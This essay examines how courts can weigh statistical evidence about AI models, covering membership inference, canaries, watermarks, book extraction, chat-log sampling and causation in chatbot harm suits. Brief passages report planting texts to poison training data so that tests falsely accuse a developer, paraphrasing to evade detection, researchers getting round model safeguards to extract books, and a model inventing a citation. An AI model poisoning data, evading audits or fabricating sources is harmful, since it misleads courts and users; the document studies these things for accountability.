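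In the weaker versions of the test, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. With a likelihood ratio of 3.8, the probability that the developer used the work exceeds 50% only if the prior is above about 21%. So the author first has to convince the court that the developer used at least a fifth of the works like hers, for example by showing that it had downloaded a library containing them. With a prior of 50%, she is already at the threshold of the civil standard before anyone runs the test. In the 2025 case over Anthropic's use of books, according to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model.

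A positive result means far less if an author had no particular reason to think the developer had used the work she tested. If only 0.2% of the tested documents were in the training data, about the share of the data that the KTH researchers replaced, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would not have been used in training.

A negative result is very weak evidence that a model was not trained on a work. The test misses 96.2% of members and correctly clears 99% of non-members, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97 and would lower a prior of 50% only to 49%. If this test replaced the imaginary one in the example of 1,000 novels, of which the developer used 100, it would flag about four of the used novels and nine of the unused ones. The other 96 authors with good claims would be told that the test found nothing. A developer should not be able to present a negative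 result as evidence in its favour.

Zhang and colleagues say nobody can pin down the false positive rate, and an error in it is especially damaging to a test that catches so few members. If the rate for the author's novel is 3% instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.8 to about 1.3, and a positive result raises a 10% prior only to 12%. By contrast, the novelist's imaginary test still had a likelihood ratio of 8 after its false positive rate doubled.

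Some researchers try to limit the false discovery rate, the proportion of accusations that are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, by Zhao, Qian and colleagues, presents a test for image classifiers that guarantees such a limit. The guarantee requires items that are known not to be in the training data and that come from the same distribution as the items under test. A claimant against a commercial developer does not have such items.

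The KTH researchers had such a supply, and they used a standard procedure to keep the false discovery rate to about 5%. Even when half of the candidates were members, the plain score produced no accusations. The standardised score correctly identified about 54 of the 4,832 members and wrongly flagged three non-members. A method strict enough to be trusted would therefore have helped about one author in 90.

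### Would a real claimant do better or worse?

The KTH researchers' biggest advantage was the twin, which no claimant would have. They also tried reference models that an outsider might plausibly obtain. A second run by the institute, which used the same data in a different order, was almost as good as the twin, with an AUC of 0.745 and 3.7% of members caught. But a claimant could train such a model only with the developer's whole dataset. The best freely available reference model for OLMo is the published model from just before the second stage. With it, the AUC fell to 0.603, and the plain score caught 1.3% of members, hardly more than the 1% of non-members it also caught. Without any reference model, the best score had an AUC of 0.566.

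The effect of a document faded as training continued. Documents added during roughly the first sixth of the stage had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. The experiment did not cover the first 4 trillion tokens. The effect of a text from that earlier stage would have had far longer to fade, although the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) was also different then. After the KTH researchers repeated the further training that the institute had used to turn the model into an assistant, on conversations, preferences and maths problems, 89% of the average effect remained, though the AUC had fallen to about 0.70.

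Commercial models are much larger than this one, which could help a claimant if larger models retain more. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, using carefully matched members and non-members. Scores improved between 1 billion and 13 billion weights and then levelled off, and the best tests had an average AUC of only 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, so a badly chosen comparison group can affect the result far more than model size does.

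Better tests could also help, but Hayes and colleagues found limits there too. Their test used 128 reference models for each verdict, yet its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the models in the usual way. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. Since about half of all the candidates were members, even the test's most confident verdicts had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. Their largest model had about 1 billion weights. These three studies don't rule out a stronger signal in the largest commercial models, but they don't give a claimant much reason to expect one.

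### A collection of works and one author

The same weak signal becomes strong when a tester can average it over many documents, because the differences between individual documents tend to cancel out while the effect of training does not. In the KTH experiment, a test on 13 matched pairs would detect that a developer had trained on one document from each pair about 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. The AUC rose from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty.

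This works only if the comparison documents are of the same kind. When the researchers trained the model on research papers, it also got better at predicting papers it had never seen, and this general improvement was larger than the extra gain for a paper it had been trained on. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the papers had been in the training data. Adding more documents would only make this mistake more certain. A publisher that compared its crime novels with unused cookery books could wrongly conclude that a developer had trained on its novels when the developer had used only other publishers' crime novels.

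The figure of 13 pairs also depends on using the twin as the reference. With the published earlier model instead, the test needs 87 pairs. The calculation also assumes that the developer used every work in the collection. If the developer used only half of them, the average effect is half as large, and by the usual formula the test needs about four times as many pairs.

Suppose that a publisher meets these conditions and shows that a developer trained on books from its catalogue. If the developer copied the publisher's whole archive, an individual author's novel was almost certainly included, and she needs no separate test. If it used only a selection, the finding gives her just a base rate, which a test on a single novel lacks. If the developer used half the catalogue, the probability that it used her novel is 50% before she tests it, and a positive test would raise that to 79%.

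That base rate is hard to estimate from the test alone. An average effect of half the expected size could mean that the developer used half the books, or that it used all of them early in training and the traces have faded. The publisher would need other evidence, such as download records, to choose between these explanations.

If the publisher owns the rights to its whole catalogue, it has an easier case than its authors, because it is the injured party whichever of its books the developer used. It needs to know which books, or how many, mainly to calculate damages. An author who owns only one novel is in much the same position as the author in the 90% crawl.

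The KTH results suggest that an author with one long novel would gain little by treating its chapters as a collection. For research papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 when the test used only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 when it used 4,096. Using the rest of the paper added almost nothing. Most of the variation is between documents, so testing more pages of the same document does not average it out. An author with a dozen novels is better off, because the novels could form a small collection.

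### Paraphrased and planted text

Everyone behaved honestly in all these experiments. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* considers a developer that expects a lawsuit and rewrites the texts before training on them. It reports an experiment in which a model with 3 billion weights was fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of texts. One version learned from the original texts and others from paraphrases that preserved the meaning. Eight membership tests had an average AUC of about 0.68 on the original version and 0.58 on the paraphrased ones. The average fell to 0.53 when the paraphrases also left out names, numbers and dates. The models trained on paraphrases answered questions about the material about as well as the model trained on the originals.

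The evidence is limited to fine-tuning, and with a more thorough form of fine-tuning, the tests performed well above chance even on paraphrased data. Paraphrasing causes missed detections rather than false accusations, but it still weakens a positive result. If a developer may have paraphrased the works it used, a used work is less likely to test positive than the test's published figures suggest, so the likelihood ratio is lower.

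Someone other than the developer could cause a false accusation, because anyone can post text online and a developer may collect it unknowingly. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates how this could work. Mangaokar and colleagues wrote texts that shared no run of seven tokens with a target document but affected the model in a similar way. They also replaced some of the documents in the training data with distorted versions to make them harder to detect. After a model was fine-tuned on the altered data, the AUC of the test that used a reference model fell from 0.647 to 0.089, meaning the test usually ranked the documents in the wrong order.

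Averaging over a collection did not protect the test from manipulation. Before the manipulation, a collection-level test correctly found no sign that the model had trained on a set of unused documents. Afterwards, by the test's calculation, a signal as strong as the one it found would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000 if the model had not used them. Mangaokar and colleagues imagine a disgruntled author who plants such texts and then sues an honest developer.

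The experiments covered only fine-tuning, with ten planted texts for each target in a training set of about 100,000 documents. The same ten texts would probably have less effect among the billions of pages in a full training run. If it had kept its data, a developer accused in this way could also search for the planted pages and show the court when they appeared and how oddly they read.

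## What evidence of training is stronger than a membership test?

An ordinary membership test is weak partly because nobody can say how often it would flag a novel like the claimant's if the developer had not trained on that novel. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection and defend three kinds of evidence that avoid it. Two of them, canaries and watermarks, work only if an author plants them before publication. The third, verbatim extraction, also works on books that are already published.

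### A random string in the page

A canary is a random string that someone places in published data to test later whether it has affected a model. Suppose a news site gives each article a random nine-digit identifier and draws 456-844-200 for one of them. Later, an expert measures how well a developer's model predicts that number and each of the other 999,999,999 possible numbers. If the developer never trained on the article, the model should predict 456-844-200 no better than the rest. If it ranks among the 1,000 numbers that the model predicts best, training is the obvious explanation.

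Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often this test makes a false accusation. Let |X| be the number of possible strings. If the expert accuses the developer when the real string ranks in the top k, the false positive rate is at most k/|X|. To see why, take any model that the draw did not influence. It puts the strings in some order, and the site was equally likely to draw any of them, so the chance that the site drew one of the top k is at most k/|X|. For the news site, that is 1,000 divided by a billion, or one in a million.

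The site drew the identifier at random, so the proof doesn't rely on randomness in training, and nobody has to retrain the model. The expert also doesn't have to score all billion numbers, only the real identifier and 999,999 others drawn at random. If the real one ranks first, the chance of that happening if the model had not trained on the site's data is again one in a million.

The proof assumes that the site drew the string at random and that the draw affected the training data only through the site's own page. The site needs a dated record of the draw, because otherwise anyone could look for a string that the model already favours and claim to have drawn it. A string hidden in a web page's code meets the second assumption unless another site copies the page, code included. A developer that trained only on the copy would then test positive, although it would still have trained on the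 article.

The proof doesn't establish how often the test succeeds when the developer used the article. A text that appears once in the training data usually leaves a faint trace, as the KTH experiment found, and a developer may strip out hidden text when it cleans its data. The expert also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. But a positive result is strong evidence even if the test usually fails. If it detected only 10% of the articles that a developer used, its likelihood ratio would be 10% divided by 0.0001%, or 100,000. That would raise a prior probability of 1% to 99.9%. The KTH researchers' plain test, with a likelihood ratio of 3.8, would raise it to about 4%.

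### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the random signal through the wording. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a program chooses words so that the text contains slightly more green tokens than it otherwise would. A model trained on enough of this text acquires a slight preference for green tokens. The owner of the text can then ask the model to write something and count the green tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage that contained 28 green tokens, where a human writer would have used about nine. The chance of a human writer using that many is about 7 in 100 trillion.

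That calculation assumes that the key was random and that each token was drawn independently, so the expert should count a repeated phrase only once. Zhang and colleagues report that the method works even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but one author's work would make up far less than that. OLMo 2, the model in the KTH experiment, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and 5% of those would fill more than a million novels. A novelist would also have to let software choose some of her words. The method better suits a company that suspects a rival of training on its chatbot's answers.

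A watermark may also fail to identify which work was used. If a publisher uses one key for its whole catalogue, a positive result shows only that the developer used some of the catalogue, so each author has only a base rate for whether their own book was included. A separate key for each book would solve this, but each key would then mark far less text and be harder to detect.

### Why a long exact match is strong evidence

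Verbatim extraction means getting a model to reproduce long passages of a text word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate its false positive rate by comparing P, the set of prompts the claimant tried, with U, the set of outputs that could plausibly have followed them. If all the plausible outputs were about equally likely beforehand, the false positive rate is at most roughly |P|/|U|. After the prompt "1 2 3 4", hardly anything is plausible except "5 6 7 8", so a match is no evidence of training. After the opening of a news report, the next two sentences could go in countless ways, so a match is much stronger evidence. Trying more prompts weakens the evidence, since 5,000 prompts make a chance match up to 5,000 times as likely as one prompt does.

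Real outputs are not equally likely and nobody can count U, so the formula is only a guide. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the false positives directly. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of an OLMo 2 model, and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage verbatim.

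| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Later passages reproduced | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18 |

A ten-token match is hardly better evidence than the KTH researchers' plain test. The figure of 18 for 50 tokens is probably far too low, because the 0.04% rate behind it comes from a single match, and the model had seen that passage elsewhere. The experiment used only 5,000 later passages, which is too few to show how much lower the true rate is.

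The probability that a model will produce a passage is better evidence of training. It is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. Even if the model gives every token a 90% chance, it will produce 50 in a row correctly only 0.5% of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on a novel published after its training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages of 50 tokens had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion. By contrast, one older Llama model has a 35% chance of continuing a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* correctly for 50 tokens. If chance were the only alternative to training, the likelihood ratio for such a match would be in the quadrillions.

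A court should not use that number, for the reason Steele and Colyvan gave about DNA. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the passage would have come out for some other reason, the likelihood ratio drops to a few hundred.

### What researchers have extracted

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of continuing it correctly for 50 tokens. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence, it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

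The same study shows that extraction often fails. Meta trained on Books3, which included *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued the company. Yet the researchers could extract less than 0.4% of the book from any model. Extraction alone would have given Kadrey almost no evidence to show a court.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with four commercial models from 2025, whose developers do not publish their training data. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their other attempts on books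 still in copyright recovered 10% or less, even though they mainly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised.

A claimant who can see a model's probabilities can prove more than one who sees only its output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have been trained on. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the later book, excluding quotations from older texts. By that measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear in its output within 100,000 attempts per passage. An order to disclose token probabilities could therefore help an author whose book the model almost never reproduces.

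### What else could explain a match

The most common innocent explanation for a model reproducing text from a book is that the text also appears elsewhere. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Models from several companies had memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that people often quote online. A model's ability to complete a famous line therefore doesn't show that its developer had the book.

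If a model reproduces a whole chapter of an unpopular novel, it is unlikely to have learned the text from copies other than the one the developer is accused of using. A whole chapter of Harry Potter could have come from other copies, since fans may have posted it. Llama's version of Harry Potter has "Mom" where the Books3 copy has "Mum", so the model had probably learned from an American copy as well. The source hardly matters if the claim is only that the developer trained on the author's words, but it matters a great deal if the claim is about how the developer got the book, as it was for the pirated library in the Anthropic case.

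Matching text can also come from the prompt. A chatbot will repeat a sentence it never saw in training if the user types it and asks for it back. Some research papers have mistaken less obvious cases of this for evidence of training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training. The study gave each model a detailed summary of every excerpt, about half as long as the excerpt itself, and collected 100 answers to each summary. It then counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. For a typical book, this means searching about 100 times as much text as the book contains for phrases like "two cups on the table".

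Researchers normally require a match to be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. The paper also contains some matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine, but he considers the coverage figures invalid. He went public because people planning lawsuits had asked him about citing the paper. He is not neutral, since he had already criticized the paper privately to its lead author, but anyone can check his main complaint by running the same procedure on a book that came out after the model was trained. If the procedure also seems to recover much of that book, the coverage figures are mostly false positives.

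### Nine song lyrics in Munich

In November 2025 a German court relied on a model's answers to decide what the model contained. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. With web search turned off, its lawyers had asked the chatbot questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" and received altered but recognisable versions of the songs. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that this amounted to copying them.

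OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by setting up some of the chatbots as "experts in song lyrics". To show how easily a user can steer a model, it gave the chatbot 13 riddles whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddles helped GEMA, because they showed how much work it takes to provoke a lyric without simply asking for it. The court also ruled out that the chatbot had produced the lyrics by chance, given their length and complexity.

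OpenAI's other, stronger objection was that nearly all the answers were "hallucinations" that differed from the real lyrics. The argument from multiplication applies only to the words that match, so an altered chorus is weaker evidence than an exact one. GEMA could have answered this by asking the models the same questions about songs released after their training. If those answers did not resemble the real lyrics, chance would be a poor explanation for the resemblance in the nine songs.

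Even without that comparison, the court's conclusion is convincing, mainly because OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. The court had to decide only whether the models had retained them, so the case doesn't show that a German court would accept extraction as proof of training. The judges did say that when the training data is unknown, experts can measure how certain the model is of its output, since models are highly certain of memorised text. This method is risky on its own, because a model can also be very certain of predictable text it has never seen. An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

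### Documents and admissions

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court had documents and the company's admissions, so it did not have to infer from the model that the books had been used. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither the plaintiffs in that case nor those who sued Meta with Kadrey had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Both courts could still consider whether the training was lawful because the use of the books was already established.

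A record that a developer downloaded a library doesn't prove that the model was trained on every book in it, since a filter may have removed some before training. A list of the files used in the final training run is much better evidence. It can show that the developer used a book like *Sandman Slim*, which extraction misses, and it can also clear a developer that did not use the book. No test of a model's answers can clear a developer, because a model may fail to reproduce a book even if it was trained on it.

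### Only stronger statistics?

None of this is naked statistical evidence, since each kind connects a particular model with a particular text. Canaries and extraction also satisfy Enoch and colleagues' sensitivity requirement. If the developer had not trained on the article, its identifier would almost certainly have ranked outside the top 1,000. But an ordinary membership test is already causally linked to training. Canaries and extraction add a much higher likelihood ratio, so a strict legal probabilist would call them stronger evidence of the same kind.

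On Smith's account of normic support, a canary alone would not be enough, even if the chance of a coincidence were one in a million. In any ranking of a billion identifiers, some 1,000 have to be in the top 1,000, just as some lottery ticket has to win. If the news site's number is there by luck, that needs no explanation. A cold DNA hit fails Smith's test for the same reason. Extraction is different because a model doesn't have to output any part of the author's novel. If it output a whole chapter that the developer had never trained on, there would have to be an explanation, such as a copy online or a search tool left switched on.

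Rejecting the canary for that reason would be hard to justify. A court that accepted such results would wrongly accuse about one in every million developers that had not used the article, far fewer than if it believed eyewitnesses. The site can usually also add other kinds of evidence, such as a server log showing that the developer's program collected the page. Without the numbers, though, a canary result is just a string that the model predicts unusually well, which means little to a judge, while an extraction result is still a page of the novel that a judge can read next to the original.

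Ordinary fact-finding can settle the remaining doubts about both kinds of evidence. A notary can confirm when the site drew its number, a web search can find other copies of a chapter, and a log of every prompt would show how many attempts failed. Such checks cannot settle the main doubt about a membership test.

Little-known authors need this evidence most and are the least likely to have it. An author can't add a canary to a novel that has already been published and copied, and extraction works best on famous books, which also have the most copies elsewhere. For an obscure novel published ten years ago, the only strong evidence is likely to be in the developer's files.

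## What does a measured rate of misbehaviour prove about one harm?

Claims about how a model treats its users usually begin with a rate, such as the share of chats that contain dangerous advice, whereas a chapter that a model repeats word for word is evidence about one book. To hold a developer responsible for one harm, a claimant may then have to show that the rate in the sample matches the rate in everyday use, that the model's behaviour caused the harm, and, if several models could have caused it, which one did.

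### Twenty-four chats in 20 million

The New York Times and four other news publishers accuse OpenAI of training on their articles and selling a chatbot that repeats them. During the case, OpenAI produced a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and its expert searched them for the publishers' articles. He found 24 verbatim copies, or 1.2 per million conversations. OpenAI reported this figure in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, and repeated it on 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled as of 11 November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

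Random error hardly matters here because the rate is tiny across the whole 95% confidence interval. The standard error of a small count is roughly its square root, or about 5 for a count of 24, so the interval runs from about 14 to 34 copies, or 0.7 to 1.7 per million chats.

The same rate implies a large number of copied passages across all use. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models. If a billion people each had one chat a week, they would have 52 billion chats a year. At 1.2 per million, about 62,000 of those would contain a copied passage.

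Both numbers are right, but they matter for different questions. The rate is relevant to whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper, which is part of the dispute over fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without a licence. The total affects how much copying OpenAI would have to answer for. A publisher needs neither number to prove that ChatGPT copied one particular article, because one chat containing it is enough.

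The rate also depends on which chats go into the denominator. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers' expert had expected between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats to contain relevant output. The publishers denied conceding that the other chats were irrelevant. In their own letter, News Plaintiffs (2025) cited OpenAI's research, which classifies 14% to 24% of chats as seeking information. OpenAI replied that a question about how to poach an egg has nothing to do with the case. The table divides the same 24 copies by the number of chats in each of these groups, assuming that all 24 fall within the group.

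| Chats counted | Number in the sample | Share that contain a copy |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | 20 million | 0.00012% |
| Chats seeking information | 2.8 to 4.8 million | 0.0005% to 0.0009% |
| Chats the publishers' expert expected to be relevant | 200 to 1,200 | 2% to 12% |

The last row is the least reliable, because the expert made his estimate before anyone had searched the sample. But it comes closest to what happens when someone wants the content of a news article, since few of the 20 million chats were about that.

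The publishers' experts found rates from 0.000002% for The Intercept to 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group. These rates are not directly comparable, though OpenAI presents them as confirmation. Each covers only some publishers' articles. The Intercept's expert must also have searched more than 20 million chats, because 0.000002% of 20 million is less than half a chat.

### What the sample has to guarantee

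A sample supports a claim about all chats only if every chat had a known, usually equal, chance of selection and any missing chats were lost for reasons unrelated to their content. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers argue that the sample fails on this point because OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the chats that the agreed procedure had picked, leaving too few in which ChatGPT had searched the web (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, they have also held back their request for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides that motion.

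Even if the missing 2 million chats had contained copies at ten times the rate of the others, the full sample would have had only about 46 copies, or 2.3 per million. The true rate could be ten times OpenAI's figure only if the missing chats had contained copies at about 90 times the rate of the rest. That is implausible if chats went missing at random, but less so if the missing chats used web search, because in those ChatGPT has just downloaded the article.

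The sample must also cover the right period. At some point OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land reports that the experts' opening reports alleged 68 copies in 108 million chats, apparently the older logs and the sample together. That is about 0.6 per million, half the rate in the sample alone. This is odd if the filter works, because adding chats from before the filter should raise the rate. But the publishers say that the older logs contain no web-search chats, so the filter may not be the only difference between the two collections.

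Finally, the search has to detect the copies in the sample. OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion automatic redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". The publishers say the later version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes their articles harder to find. A search for verbatim text would also miss lightly reworded copies, such as the altered song lyrics in the Munich case.

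The publishers still want to use individual chats from the sample to show how ChatGPT treats their work, which is consistent with their attack on the sample. A chat that contains a copied article proves one instance of copying, however it got into the sample, so a biased sample can show that something happened even though it can't show how often.

Deliberate tests have the opposite weakness, because nobody knows how often real users behave like the testers. OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles, collected over 68,000 answers and found no copies. When a test finds nothing in n independent attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n, or 44 per million here. That is 37 times the rate in the logs, so finding nothing is weak reassurance. Answers about the same article are also not independent, and if we count by article instead, finding no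 copies in 710 is compatible with a model that would copy up to 0.4% of articles.

The publishers' experts tested the models much more heavily, with over 250 million prompts and special access. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each. OpenAI presents this as low, but the Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000.

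### How large a sample? Concord v. Anthropic

Lawyers in the OpenAI case took part of their sampling approach from an earlier dispute, in which music publishers led by Concord allege that Anthropic trained its Claude models on song lyrics and that Claude repeats them to users. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of its chats. The two sides then disagreed about how many chats that meant.

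An expert for Anthropic, Chen (2025), in *Chen Decl. ISO Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, set out the terms of the standard calculation. For a very large collection, the number of chats needed is:

n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²)

Here Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the proportion of chats that are relevant. E is the relative margin of error, so an estimate of 100 per million with an E of 25% has an interval of 75 to 125 per million. Anthropic and the music publishers both accepted a p of 0.00006, or 60 relevant chats per million. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) states that Anthropic wanted an E of 25%, which requires about 1 million chats. The publishers wanted 5% and asked for 24.5 million.

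The formula does not include the size of the whole collection. When p is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on the number of relevant chats in the sample, and E is about 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. The table also includes the ChatGPT sample for comparison.

| Sample | Chats | Relevant chats | Relative margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | 60 expected | 25% |
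| The judge's order | 5 million | 300 expected | 11.3% |
| The music publishers' proposal | 24.5 million | 1,470 expected | 5% |
| ChatGPT sample | 20 million | 24 copies found | 40% |

OpenAI's expert thus got a less precise rate from 20 million chats than Anthropic expected from 1 million, because verbatim copies were 50 times rarer than the parties in Concord had assumed (60 per million). Matching the precision of the Concord order would take about 250 million chats. A court has to guess the rate before it picks a sample size, and if it guesses too high, even a large sample can contain few useful chats.

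Van Keulen settled on 5 million in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), after both experts accepted that anything from 10% to 25% would be valid. She also struck out a paragraph of Chen's statement because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format a citation, and it had invented the article's title and authors. The lawyers in the OpenAI case later adopted the formula and the 5 million figure for two samples of their own, according to the sampling protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*.

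Anthropic had proposed a random draw from all of Claude's chats, but the judge required half of the 5 million to come from the four weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. A lawsuit gives a developer a reason to add safeguards, and the split guards against the bias this could cause. But it can also overrepresent the earlier chats. If 100 chats per million contained lyrics before the suit and 20 per million afterwards, the rate in the combined sample would be 60 per million. If five times as many chats took place after the suit as before it, the true rate over the whole period would be only 33 per million. An expert can correct for this by weighting each half by its period's share of all chats.

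Van Keulen also refused, at least at that stage, to make the music publishers disclose the prompts that had failed to produce lyrics. The publishers had handed over the roughly 4,700 prompts and answers they relied on, and she treated the rest as their lawyers' confidential preparation. Those 4,700 can show that Claude can repeat lyrics, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without the failures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, lists a hearing on 21 October 2026 on whether to decide the case without a trial.

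### From a rate to a cause

Even an exact rate is only a starting point in an individual case. The chatbot in the first example gave dangerous advice in 3% of its answers to medical questions. Suppose a man asks it about a rash, follows its advice and ends up in hospital, but has deleted the chat. The probability that he got dangerous advice is higher than 3%, because his injury is also evidence. If dangerous advice makes such an injury 50 times as likely as sound advice does, the odds rise from 3:97 to 150:97, a probability of about 61%. The factor of 50 has to come from medical evidence, because testing the chatbot can't measure it.

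In most disputes over drugs and chemicals, everyone knows that the claimant was exposed, and the question is whether the exposure caused the illness. Epidemiologists answer for groups. The relative risk, RR, is the risk of a harm among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people without the exposure. Suppose that 30 in 100,000 exposed people fall ill, against 10 in 100,000 of the others. RR is 3. About 10 of the 30 would have fallen ill anyway, so the exposure accounts for the other 20. The probability that it caused the illness of one exposed person, about whom nothing else is known, is 20 in 30, or 67%. The general formula is:

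probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

An RR of 2 gives exactly 50%, so some courts look for an RR above 2. The best-known decision is the Ninth Circuit's second ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where the judges required evidence that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The formula also gives the 15% in Enid Costello's asbestos case, where the RR was about 1.18. Other courts are more flexible. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), the New Jersey Supreme Court treated an RR of 2 as one piece of evidence among others, because facts about the claimant can make their probability higher or lower than the group's.

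The formula misleads when the two groups differ in more than the exposure. Scott's *When AI Performance Becomes a Legal Dispute* gives the example of an online clothing shop with an AI tool that recommends sizes. Customers who use the tool may already be hard to fit, so they may return more clothes even if the tool works well. Chatbots that people confide in present the same problem. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users were already in a mental health crisis, compared with 2% of non-users, and that the chatbot has no effect on suicide. If the yearly risk of suicide is 100 in 100,000 for people in crisis and 5 in 100,000 for everyone else, the risk is 14.5 in 100,000 among users and 6.9 among non-users. RR is then 2.1, and the formula gives a 52% probability that the chatbot caused any one user's suicide.

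The formula can also err in the developer's favour. Suppose a chatbot prevents 30 of every 100 suicides that would have happened without it, but causes 20 others. Then 90 people die, so RR is 0.9 and the formula gives a negative number, although the chatbot caused 20 of the deaths. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have pointed out that the formula can also miss harms that a product only hastens. If a drug brings forward heart attacks that patients would have had a year later, a long study may count the same number in both groups. RR would then be 1, even though the drug caused every early attack. The formula counts only excess cases, so without further assumptions it gives a minimum for the share of cases caused.

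### The chatbot death suits

Several families have sued chatbot makers over the suicides of their relatives. Megan Garcia, whose son was 14, sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court will decide what caused her son's death. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, and Zane Shamblin's family did the same in November. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists these suits among the first major ones over chatbots, which courts have only started to decide.

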